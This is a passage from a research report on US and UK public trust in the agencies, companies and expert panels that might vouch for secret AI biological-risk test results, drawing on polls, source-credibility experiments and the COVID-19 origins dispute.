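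KFF's series fits less well, because Democrats' trust had already fallen to 70% by April 2025, long before the largest changes to the vaccine schedule. But KFF's earlier figure is from September 2023, so some of the fall could have happened before Trump returned to office.

Annenberg has polled more often, and its results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026) reports that confidence in the CDC fell from 76% in February 2024 to 67% in February 2025, when Kennedy was just taking office and had changed very little. It fell again in December 2025, the month the CDC stopped recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns, and was at 60% in February 2026. So more than half of the fall came before most of the policy changes. However, these figures are for all adults, and the timing may be different for Democrats alone.

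Confidence in NIH also fell, from 75% to 67% and then to 62%, although NIH doesn't set vaccine schedules. People may have been reacting to the administration's cuts in research grants, or they may judge the federal health agencies as a group. Harvard's results suggest that distrust spreads from one health agency to others. Trust in state health departments fell from 80% to 66% in a year, and in local ones from 82% to 70%, although the federal government doesn't appoint their leaders.

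People's own explanations favor the second account. In KFF's poll, 80% of Democrats who had heard of the new vaccine schedule said it lowered their trust in federal health agencies, while about half of Republicans who had heard of it said it made no difference. In Harvard's poll, 68% of adults agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced federal recommendations too much, and 60% agreed that agencies had made too many decisions without following standard processes. These explanations are somewhat suspect, because a Democrat who already disliked the administration would readily have agreed with such criticisms, whatever had first lowered their trust.

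Some of the fall in trust may have little to do with health. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports record lows in Gallup's measures of trust in all three branches of the federal government and in the government's handling of domestic and international problems. *As midterms approach, new poll finds that few Americans trust campaigns* (PBS News, 2026) describes similar growth in scepticism about government information on elections, foreign affairs and the environment.

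A change of president probably affects both parties' views of the CDC, but the pandemic and the events of 2025 seem to have changed them much more. If so, electing a Democratic president might not be enough to restore Democrats' trust. Under a Republican president, the agency has regained only part of the trust it lost among Republicans.

### When a health agency and another body disagree

When a poll asks general questions about trust, respondents can say they trust everyone. In its February 2026 survey of 1,650 adults, Annenberg also asked respondents to choose between two bodies that disagreed, which is closer to the situation people face when experts dispute a risk.

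If the American Medical Association (AMA) and the CDC disagreed about whether a vaccine was safe, 34% of respondents would be more likely to accept the AMA's recommendation and 15% the CDC's. Another 34% were not sure, and 17% would accept neither. A different sample had given almost the same answers in November 2025. On whether newborns should receive the hepatitis B vaccine, 42% would side with the American Academy of Pediatrics and 11% with the CDC. The academy and the CDC did disagree on this, as the academy had publicly recommended keeping the old policy.

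The pattern also holds outside medicine. When asked about a disagreement over the causes of climate change, 30% of respondents chose the National Academy of Sciences, part of the National Academies, and 14% chose the Environmental Protection Agency. More than half chose neither or were not sure.

In all three cases, many more people sided with the body outside the government than with the government body, but they were never a majority. Far more people express confidence in these associations than would take their side in a dispute. For example, 73% were confident in the AMA, but fewer than half as many would accept its word on a vaccine over the CDC's. Some of the others may not know what the dispute is about, or may think that two respectable bodies cancel each other out when they openly disagree, much as two equally accurate sources do under Bayes' rule.

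Annenberg also found that 67% of adults were confident in career scientists at the federal health agencies, but only 43% were confident in the agencies' leaders. Someone who tells a pollster they distrust the CDC may be thinking of Kennedy, and might believe one of its findings if it came from a laboratory scientist they thought was free of his influence.

### What general trust leaves open about AI and biology

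Pew's question about the public's best interests is mainly about what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence, and Gallup's is about performance. Neither measures whether people think a body is able to test an AI model. Someone who distrusts the CDC on vaccines may still trust its knowledge of dangerous pathogens.

These polls also don't show which way people expect an agency to lean. In KFF's January poll, only 34% of adults had at least some confidence that federal health agencies act without interference from outside interests, which indicates widespread suspicion of bias. But a Democrat who thinks the CDC's current leaders would play down any risk that embarrassed the administration would still have reason to take the agency's alarm about an AI model very seriously, even though a low trust score would predict disbelief.

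The results on vaccine disputes are an uncertain guide for another reason. Pediatricians could contradict the CDC because the research on hepatitis B is public, but they cannot see withheld evidence about AI. Neither can the family doctors and nurses in whom 87% of Annenberg's respondents had confidence in August 2026, so most of the people Americans trust most about health are in no position to attest to that evidence.

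Trust may depend a good deal on whether people can check a claim. In Pew's survey from autumn 2026, 72% of Americans had a favorable opinion of the National Weather Service, and its support crossed party lines. The Weather Service is a federal scientific agency under the same president as the CDC, so Americans have not simply turned against government science. Most people have little personal stake in disputing a forecast, and they learn within a day or two whether it was right. An agency that vouches for secret test results cannot build a public record this way.

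Pew asked about twelve agencies, but not about NIST, the parent of the US testing centre. Even after the CDC had been in the news almost continuously for six years, 14% of adults were not sure what they thought of it.

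## Polls on who should test AI

In polls on who should test powerful AI systems, people usually favor independent experts most and AI companies least, with government in between. Republicans and Democrats differ much less on this than on trust in scientists or the CDC. But most of the questions are about who should run the tests, and a person may want a body to test AI without believing what it reports. Few polls name a specific testing body or mention biological weapons.

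### Experts, government and companies

In 2025, Gallup surveyed Americans with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that studies technological competition between countries. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% of adults thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, while 48% chose the government and 37% chose the companies themselves. These shares total 157%, so many people gave more than one answer, and at least a fifth must have chosen both independent experts and the government. The figures therefore show how many people find each tester acceptable, but not which one they prefer. Vigers and Lall don't break the answers down by party.

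In June 2026, the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). It found that 89% supported a legal requirement for independent, third-party review of the most powerful AI systems before companies deploy them. The same share supported requiring companies to publish their safety test results. For biological risks, these two requirements may conflict, because a reviewer could see some results that are withheld from the public. The published poll results don't show whether people would accept companies withholding dangerous details. Some would presumably accept the reviewer's conclusion, while others might suspect the company of hiding something.

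Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot of trust in them. In the same poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Gallup found in 2026 that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had declined.

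Such distrust makes a company's reassurances about its own model less convincing, and it may make the company's warnings less convincing too. In a Verasight poll, 43% of respondents thought the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. People who see self-interest in a company's call for regulation may also see it in a warning about biological weapons.

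In 2018, Americans had more confidence in technology companies than in the federal government to manage AI in the public's best interests. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 adults and found that 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies, compared with 26% for the federal government. University researchers (50%) and the US military (49%) ranked highest in a separate question about who should be trusted to develop AI. Quinnipiac's figure of 24% with some or a lot of trust does not measure a decline from 41%, because Quinnipiac asked about the leaders of AI companies.

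### Wanting government tests but doubting the government

In the newer polls, more people usually favor the government than the companies. When the two disagree about safety, 49% of Verasight's respondents would give the government the final say and 16% the companies, with 35% not sure. Verasight's question about a particular case involving Anthropic comes closest to measuring whose word people believe. On that question, 30% trusted the US government more to determine whether the model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Many people who hear a claim about AI biorisk may also be too unfamiliar with the situation to have an opinion.

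Many people evidently want the government, rather than the companies, to test AI, but doubt that it will do the job well. In one poll in May 2026, 82% of voters supported White House vetting of AI systems. In another that month, two-thirds of the 2,064 adults polled by CBS News (2026) thought that US government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use of AI. Most Democrats and independents took this view, while Republicans were divided.

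*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND Corporation panel survey of 2,000 adults, conducted in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at six or higher. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who gave a substantive answer, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a public-private partnership, ahead of private firms, the US government and foreign governments.

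Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion, but it could also mean that a person trusted none of the bodies on the list. An attester may be able to win over someone with no opinion but will struggle with someone who has already rejected every kind of institution. Managing an AI system is also a different job from testing one, so a person might want American companies to run the systems and an international body to inspect them.

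The same survey suggests that people who care most about oversight favor international bodies. Its regression implies that the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23% for each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring. The odds of choosing the US government rose by about 12%, and the odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9%. The regression controlled for age, sex, income and views about competition with China, but not for party, so it can't show whether Republicans and Democrats favor different bodies.

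### Polls that name the US testing centre

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which TIME describes as an advocate of a more cautious approach to AI, asked 1,007 likely voters whether the US testing centre should be made permanent by law. The institute used the centre's name at the time and described it as a government office that evaluates threats "like cyberattacks and bioweapons". It told respondents that a future administration could abolish the centre, and gave them arguments for and against making it permanent. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows 64% in favor and 17% against, with almost no difference between Democrats (67%) and Republicans (66%).

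The AI Policy Institute had asked a similar question in January 2025, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. In its *AIPI Toplines* (2025), 56% of respondents supported making the centre permanent, including 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans. Seventeen months later, this 15-point partisan gap had almost vanished, because Republican support had risen by 18 points while Democratic support had hardly changed. The Republican increase is probably too large to be explained by sampling error alone.

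The centre's new name or its takeover by a Republican administration may explain the different results, but the two polls also differ in other ways. The earlier one sampled adults in general, and its question mentioned individual rights but not biological weapons. The later question mentioned the centre's agreements with AI companies and consistent testing "regardless of who is in office", which might have reassured Democrats who distrust the current administration. The share who were not sure also fell, from 32% to 20%. The two results are at most a hint that Republicans have warmed to the centre. Democrats did not turn against it as they did against the CDC.

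On another question in the 2026 poll, 59% favored letting "government experts" test advanced models for dangers such as bioweapons, cyberattacks and nuclear attacks, and 23% were against. Republicans were more favorable than Democrats, by 65% to 56%, though the margin of error on that gap is about ten points. On a separate question, 71% supported a law requiring companies to conduct safety tests before release, including 72% in each party. Both questions included a warning about too much government power over AI. Support for testing by government experts was therefore 16 points lower than support for required company testing among Democrats, and seven points lower among Republicans. The larger difference among Democrats may reflect distrust of the Trump administration, but the questions also described the tests differently.

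The AI Policy Institute's own report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), finds that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. Support was highest when the choice was between safety standards and no regulation at all, and lowest for the tests by government experts. One chart in the report omits two measures that fewer than 65% of Republicans supported, government-led safety standards (61%) and shared standards with other countries (49%), although according to its title every oversight measure in the poll had the support of at least 65% of Republicans.

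The sample came from opt-in web panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, so its margins of error are only approximate. The questions also listed biological weapons along with other dangers, so the answers don't show whom people would want to test for biological risk in particular. Someone who trusts a computer security agency to test for hacking risks might prefer that a health agency test for risks involving viruses.

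### Naming the White House

Democrats and Republicans see similar levels of risk in AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, in which 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. The parties did differ in whether they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. So even people who agree about the risk may disagree once they know who is speaking.

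A poll from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family life, may illustrate how this might happen. The institute and YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans on 7 May 2026, after reports that the White House was considering a formal review of new AI models. *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety. The two groups were equally supportive on two questions that did not present the policy as the White House's. Among all voters, 88% wanted evaluations for national security and 87% for the well-being of children and families.

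The researchers had expected Harris voters to be less supportive of a policy from the Trump White House, and more supportive when the questions didn't mention the White House. The results fit that prediction, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to hear about the White House or not, and the questions also differed in other ways. One was about vetting for safety in general, while the others mentioned national security and families, which may appeal to more people whoever does the work. When nearly 90% of people agree with something, there is also little room for a gap between parties. A proper test would give two random halves of the sample the same question, with "the White House" in one version and a neutral phrase in the other.

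If the name did have an effect, it mostly made Harris voters indifferent. Only 5% of them opposed the proposal, compared with 3% of Trump voters, but 16% were neutral, compared with 7% of Trump voters. The difference in neutral answers accounts for nine points of the 11-point gap in support. Harris voters may have been reluctant to praise the president. Their answers don't show whether they would have believed a White House finding that a model was safe.

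Respondents don't always follow the White House, either. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, taken shortly after the administration published a plan opposing AI regulation. Respondents first read a briefing and arguments from both sides. Majorities found the arguments against regulation convincing, yet 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats wanted AI programs that make decisions about matters such as hiring, banking and healthcare to pass a government test before use. Overall support was 79%, almost the same as in 2024. The tests would look for bias, security flaws and breaches of regulations. Support for them may not carry over to tests for biological risk, whose results people would be less able to check.

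| Poll | Proposal | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | Make the US AI Safety Institute permanent | 63% | 48% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Make the renamed centre permanent | 67% | 66% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Let government experts test models | 56% | 65% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Make companies test models | 72% | 72% |
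| Program for Public Consultation, August 2025 | Require a government test for decision-making AI | 81% | 84% |
| Institute for Family Studies, May 2026 | White House vetting of AI systems | 79% | 90% |

### Polls in the United Kingdom

British opinion was similar to American opinion even before the UK institute existed. In October 2023, the *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, covered nine countries, with 1,090 respondents in the UK. Of the UK respondents, 76% agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI, and 62% supported tests by a government-backed AI safety institute. Majorities in every country supported both proposals, with the lowest support in Japan. In nearly all the countries, more than half of respondents were worried about AI helping to design biological weapons.

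A more recent survey measured support for government inspection of AI, but not for the institute specifically. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports the views of 2,911 adults whom YouGov surveyed in December 2025. Asked to choose between two statements, 78% preferred letting the government inspect big technology companies' AI systems and stop any that were too risky over trusting leading companies to manage safety voluntarily. The chart of the results labels this item with the institute's initials, and a summary on the website of Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* presents the 78% as support for giving powers to "the AI Security Institute, or similar". But the statement itself mentioned only the government. Some respondents may have had a regulator or the police in mind, and some may never have heard of the institute.

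Stone also found that 85% of respondents wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, but 80% had little or no trust in the government's ability to control AI, the same combination of views found in the United States. Among the institutions and public figures respondents rated, independent regulators and the police came near the top, while Elon Musk and Keir Starmer, the prime minister at the time, came at the bottom. A British tester might therefore be trusted more if it kept some distance from ministers. About half (52%) were very or extremely concerned about AI being used to create biological weapons, though Stone describes this as a risk that people fear but consider remote.

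British polls differ widely on support for an independent AI regulator. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* covers polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, in which 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. The research organization NatCen reports that 58% thought an independent regulator should ensure the safe use of AI. The difference may come from the question format, since people readily approve of a regulator when offered no alternative. In NatCen's results, adults under 45 leaned towards company-led oversight, and those aged 55 and over towards government or independent oversight.

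### Who counts as an independent expert

Almost everyone can support testing by "independent experts" because each person can imagine a different tester, such as a university professor or a retired military scientist. "Independent" could mean independent of AI companies, the government, a political party or foreign influence. A Democrat who wants experts free of the Trump administration and a Republican who wants experts free of universities would give a pollster the same answer, but they might disagree about every actual candidate for the job.

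It can also be hard to find testers who are both independent and expert, since many of the people who know most about advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. In one of Stone's focus groups, a British civil servant complained that the government's advisory bodies on AI were "heavily populated with people from the frontier labs". The independence of non-profit testers can be disputed too. Some respondents would surely call the researchers behind the eight-week laboratory trial independent, while others would object that an association of AI companies helped pay for it.

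Opinion divides when polls offer more specific options. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. The most popular choices to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI were international scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations, with technology companies fourth. But people who scored low on a quiz about what AI can do put technology companies first.

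The survey also asked whom people trusted most for guidance on AI safety, which is closer to asking whose word they would take. University researchers, international bodies and researchers at non-profits were common choices, but one in five adults trusted nobody. That share rose to 29% among conservatives and 31% among Republican women. It was also 26% among those who scored highest on the quiz, so explaining AI to the public might not be enough to create trust in the people who test it.

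Naming an organization can also lower support for it. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had more confidence in "tech companies" than in any of the big technology companies listed by name, and Facebook was far behind the rest. About one in five had no opinion of less familiar bodies, such as the physics laboratory CERN and an association of AI scientists, even after reading a short description. Gallup's 72% for independent experts also refers to a category, and a real panel with named members, funders and a history might not match it. Pollsters could learn more by asking respondents whom they had in mind, or by describing a particular tester and varying who pays for its work.

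## Experiments on who is believed

Polls record whom people say they trust, while experiments can test whether changing the speaker changes listeners' minds. Researchers give randomly assigned groups the same message from different speakers, or tell only one group something about the speaker. Because the assignment is random, any large difference between the groups comes from what the researchers varied. The poll on White House vetting lacked random assignment. The experiments described here are mostly about climate change, vaccines and elections, so their results don't apply directly to AI.

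### Judging an expert by the conclusion

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman ran the best-known experiment of this kind for *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011). They introduced about 1,500 American adults to a fictional member of the National Academy of Sciences with a doctorate and a professorship from elite universities. Some read a passage in which he called climate change an established danger, and others read one in which he called the evidence unsettled. Everyone then said whether they considered him a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

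The scientist had the same credentials whether he raised the alarm or was reassuring. When he raised the alarm, people with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than those with egalitarian values to call him an expert. When he was reassuring, the egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than the individualists to call him one.

The participants may have been protecting their group's beliefs, as Kahan argues, or they may have judged an unfamiliar source by whether its message fitted what they already believed. Either way, an attester's credentials may not help it much with an audience that already has a firm view, though so far few people have one about AI and biological weapons.

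### Taking a political side

A source can also lose credibility over something unrelated to its claim. In October 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In summer 2021, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 American adults for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. He told a random half about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design. He analysed the 3,885 who supported either Biden or Trump.

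After Trump supporters learned of the endorsement, their trust that *Nature* is well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations, enough to move a typical Trump supporter to about the bottom fifth of the whole sample. Their trust in its impartiality fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. The gap between the two groups in trust that the journal is well informed grew from 0.39 to 1.35 standard deviations.

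Zhang also offered participants articles from a choice of sources about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants. About 37% of the Trump supporters in the control group asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had learned of the endorsement. People sometimes express partisan hostility in surveys without acting on it, but here the endorsement made Trump supporters less likely to request *Nature*'s information about their own health while the Delta variant was spreading.

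The endorsement hurt views of scientists in general much less, lowering ratings of how informed they are by 0.13 standard deviations and how unbiased they are by 0.16. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin reanalysed the experiment in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* and found the loss of trust in *Nature* more robust than the loss of trust in scientists. The endorsement did not measurably help Biden, since neither candidate's supporters changed their views of how the two would handle the pandemic.

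Individual scientists also lose credibility when they express political views. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) first examined the posts of 98,000 scientists on Twitter between 2016 and 2022 and found a good deal of political expression. They then showed invented academic profiles with different political leanings to 135 journalists and to between 3,700 and 4,000 members of the American public, depending on the version of the paper. Politically neutral scientists were rated the most credible, and the penalty grew with the strength of the political posts. Because the experiment varied individual scientists, the result bears most directly on the named members of an expert panel, whose past posts a sceptical listener can look up.

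### Speakers who break with their own side

Under the likelihood-ratio model, a statement that goes against the speaker's perceived bias should be unusually persuasive. *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) comes close to testing this with a survey experiment that varied who delivered a correction about the scientific consensus on climate change. Republicans who spoke against their party's interest were the most persuasive, ahead of scientists, according to UConn Today, the University of Connecticut's news service.

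In a newspaper article about the work, *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) suggest that Republicans who break with their party on climate change may be persuasive because doing so is rare and politically risky. Their example is Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who lost a primary in 2010 after advocating action on climate change. They add that such a stance may attract more attention because it rejects the party line.

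The result supports the prediction, but Republican listeners might believe a Republican who accepts climate science either because he is going against his bias or because he belongs to their party. Researchers could separate these explanations by studying Democratic listeners, who would see him as an opponent making a concession, or by testing a speaker with a known bias and no party, such as an AI company that warns about its own model.

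In spring 2021, Trump's endorsement of COVID-19 vaccines gave researchers another case of unwelcome advice from an ally. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 387 unvaccinated Trump voters to see a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine, a video of an expert giving facts, or neither. Compared with the control group, those who saw Trump were 85% more likely to say "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get vaccinated. This favors the view that people use a speaker's party to judge his interests, since listeners protecting their group's position could have discounted him. But the sample was small, so the true effect could be much smaller. Trump also claimed credit for the vaccines, so his supporters may not have thought he was speaking against his interest.

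### Presidents, a doctor and the CDC

In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) report the largest set of experiments, ten in all, with 85,191 American respondents between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was available, they asked people whether they would take a free one. They told everyone to assume that the vaccine had only mild side effects and would protect them for at least a year, and they told randomly chosen groups that somebody had endorsed it. The possible endorsers included Trump, the government scientist Anthony Fauci, and the respondent's own doctor, pharmacy or religious leader.

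The researchers repeated the experiment the next spring with some new endorsers, this time only among people who were still unvaccinated. They also ran two experiments on masks, in which they added the words "Following CDC recommendations" to whichever of three policies the agency supported at the time.

| Name added to the question | Date | Respondents | Change in average support | Margin of error |
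|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | October 2020 | All adults | −9.2 points | ±5.1 |
| Fauci | October 2020 | All adults | +5.5 points | ±4.7 |
| Biden | Spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | −9.7 points | ±7.1 |
| Obama | Spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | −10.9 points | ±6.9 |
| CDC, relaxing its mask advice | June 2021 | All adults | +6.0 points | ±1.4 |
| CDC, tightening its mask advice | September 2021 | All adults | +1.5 points | ±1.4 |

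Trump's name made Democrats less willing to take the vaccine and strong Republicans more willing. Democrats reacted against his endorsement rather than ignoring it, even though they had been told to assume that the vaccine was safe. Fauci's name had no clear partisan effect in October 2020. When the question included both names, the harm from Trump's endorsement disappeared, and so did the split between the parties. Attesters who expect hostility from one party might therefore be able to limit the damage by making a joint statement with a less political body.

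The results from spring 2021 fit the theory poorly. Endorsements from Biden and Obama put off unvaccinated Democrats as well as Republicans. The researchers, who were surprised by this, suggest that Democrats who were still unvaccinated by then may have had weak ties to the party, or may have thought that a vaccine which needed endorsing had something wrong with it. If the second explanation is right, using famous people to reassure the public about an AI model could also raise suspicion. Fauci's endorsement no longer helped by then, but the respondents were also a different and more reluctant group.

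The CDC persuaded Democrats and Republicans by about the same amount in both mask experiments, each of which had more than 30,000 respondents. Its effect was four times as large when it relaxed its advice in June as when it tightened it in September. The simpler of two possible explanations is that fewer people were left to persuade in September, when 68% of the control group already supported the stricter policy. Only 24% had supported the relaxed policy in June. The other is that people thought of the CDC as cautious and found its relaxed advice more persuasive because it went against that perceived bias, but Baxter-King and colleagues did not design the experiments to test this.

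These experiments predate the collapse of Democrats' trust in the CDC, so the agency's name might well divide the parties today. They also measured whether people would accept advice, and a person can follow advice about masks out of habit or courtesy without believing any particular fact.

### Openness and trust

Other researchers have kept the speaker the same and varied how much it reveals. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some read vague, reassuring statements about a vaccine, and others read specific information about its good or bad features. Openness about the bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and encouraged belief in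 conspiracy theories, without making people more willing to take the vaccine.

The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work in public communication, summarizes two randomized trials from 2022 with a similar lesson. People who started out negative or neutral about a message's content found balanced information more trustworthy than writing meant to persuade. Writers who try to maximize their influence may lose some of their readers' trust, particularly among those who already disagree.

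Admitting uncertainty does not always increase trust. In late 2025, the CDC changed its web page on vaccines and autism to say that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause autism, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC*. The psychologist Robert Böhm and three colleagues showed some American adults the old text, which said there was no link, and others the new text, while a third group served as a control. The sample numbered 2,989, according to LISAvienna, which promotes the life sciences in Vienna. People who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated, and trusted the CDC less, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026).

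So a message can change what people think of a risk while reducing trust in the body that delivers it. In the Danish and American vaccine experiments, openness about a vaccine's drawbacks also made people less willing to be vaccinated, but it increased trust in the authorities. A researcher who measured only willingness to be vaccinated would have missed the effect on trust.

The new CDC text closely resembles AI companies' statements that their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. But decades of research have found no link between vaccines and autism, while the evidence on AI and biological weapons is thin and mixed, so the companies' phrase may fairly describe what they know. Readers could still take it as an alarm, as they seem to have done with the CDC's text, and think less of the companies for using it. The University of Copenhagen researchers recommend stating uncertainty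 in proportion to the whole body of evidence, but the public can see only part of the evidence on AI.

### From public evidence to secret evidence

Who makes a claim probably matters more when the evidence is secret. Zhang showed his participants a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The endorsement had greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal, but it had no significant effect on whether they believed this statement. They had presumably heard about climate change many times and had other reasons for their opinions. Someone who hears that secret tests found an AI model dangerous has few other reasons to believe or doubt it, so distrust of whoever vouches for the result could determine whether they believe it.

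Partisan reactions may, however, be weaker for AI than for climate change or vaccines. Democrats and Republicans still see similar risk in AI, so fewer people would have to abandon their group's position to accept an unwelcome finding. This could change quickly if a party leader took a position on AI and biological weapons. In March 2020, Democrats and Republicans supported cancelling large gatherings almost equally, but by the autumn they were divided over pandemic restrictions.

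The experiments on openness are the hardest to apply. A health authority that is vague about a vaccine's side effects could publish them, so readers may suspect it is hiding something. An attester with dangerous test results has a better reason to withhold them. It can still explain its methods, say who checked the work, describe in general terms what it has withheld and give its reasons. The vaccine experiments don't show whether people would accept this as openness or see it as another kind of vague reassurance.

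Participants also already knew a lot about Trump, Biden and Fauci. Many Americans would know nothing about the US testing centre, so its name alone might have no effect. They might react instead to the words "government" or "Commerce Department", or to whatever description the researchers gave them.

How long any of these effects last is uncertain. Baxter-King and colleagues measured people's intentions in the same survey that showed them the message, and Zhang says his one-off experiment leaves the question open. He does have indirect evidence, though, that participants learned something instead of just reacting to a reminder of politics. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. A reminder alone should have affected both groups equally. But even those who were sure lost some trust, so part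 of the effect may have been a passing irritation.

### A direct test

The most direct experiment would take one claim about AI biorisk and randomly vary only who vouches for it and whether it is alarming or reassuring. The alarming version might read: "Secret tests show that a new AI model gives untrained people serious help towards making a biological weapon." The reassuring version would replace "gives" with "does not give". The CDC, the US testing centre, the National Security Agency, the National Academies, an independent panel or the company that made the model could vouch for the claim, and a seventh group would see it with no one vouching for it. With an alarming and a reassuring version for each, that makes 14 versions, and each participant would see one.

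Participants would estimate the chance that the model is dangerous before and after reading the statement. Moving from 20% to 50% raises the odds from 0.25 to 1, which implies that the participant gave the statement a likelihood ratio of 4. Researchers could then compare how much weight Democrats and Republicans give to alarm and to reassurance from each body. They would have to watch for people who answer "50%" when they mean that they have no idea.

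Testing the prediction about perceived bias also requires measuring what participants expect each body to say. Asking just before the statement might make people suspicious, so it would be better to ask in a separate survey a few weeks earlier. That survey could also ask whether each body is competent to test an AI model, because doubts about competence should weaken both alarms and reassurances, while a suspected bias should weaken one and strengthen the other.

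Even then, people who expect the CDC to play down risks will differ in many other ways from people who don't, so a cleaner method is to create the expectation in the experiment. Researchers could invent a panel of scientists and tell half the participants that its members had spent years warning about AI, and the other half that they had spent years calling such warnings exaggerated. If the prediction is right, participants should find a warning more persuasive from the supposed sceptics and reassurance more persuasive from the supposed worriers. If they instead rate the panel as less expert whenever it contradicts their own party, that would support the account that people protect their group.

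The experiment could also test the effect of secrecy by randomly varying how much participants are told. Some would read only that the details are secret, and others would also read why they are secret, how the testers worked and who reviewed the results.

The sample would have to be large. If about half of the participants believe a statement, the study would need roughly 400 members of a party for each version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two attesters within that party. Showing that the difference is ten points larger in one party than in the other would take about 800 members of each party per version. With 14 versions and two parties, that comes to about 22,000 people, fewer than Baxter-King and colleagues interviewed in a single wave of their later surveys. A study with four attesters would cost much less and might still settle the main question.

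Researchers would have to survey people again a month or so later to find out whether the effects last. If participants read an invented warning from a real agency, the researchers should, ethically, tell them promptly that it was false, but the second survey would then measure how people reacted to being deceived. Asking participants to suppose that the CDC had announced something avoids the deception but is less realistic. A true statement would be better still, such as a finding from the US and UK institutes' joint tests, which researchers could truthfully attribute to either institute or to both. They could run that version in both countries.

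## COVID-19 origins and the credibility of virologists and NIH

The argument over COVID-19's origin is probably the closest real case to a dispute about secret AI tests. The public wanted to know whether a laboratory had caused a disaster, but much of the evidence was out of reach, and the virologists best able to interpret the rest belonged to the field under suspicion. The question is still unsettled. Most virologists think the virus passed to people from animals, probably at or near a market in Wuhan, China. Others suspect an accident at a Wuhan laboratory, usually the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Much is now public about what the scientists said, what they thought in private and what they left out.

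### Two early reassurances

On 19 February 2020, the medical journal *The Lancet* published a statement in which 27 scientists condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They declared no competing interests. Later that year, the campaign group US Right to Know obtained emails showing that Peter Daszak had drafted the statement and had discussed with colleagues how to stop it from looking like the work of one organization. Daszak was president of the EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology and passed American research money to it. In June 2021, *The Lancet* invited the signatories to revise their disclosures, and Daszak gave a much longer account of his work in China.

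An accident at the Wuhan institute would have been a catastrophe for EcoHealth, so Daszak had a reason to deny one whether or not he believed his denial. The 27 signatures were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because people who signed Daszak's draft had not each reached its conclusion independently. Under the rates in the earlier table, someone who put the chance of a laboratory accident at 20% and thought the statement was neutral would have lowered their estimate to 3%, and should have raised it back to 15% on learning of Daszak's role.

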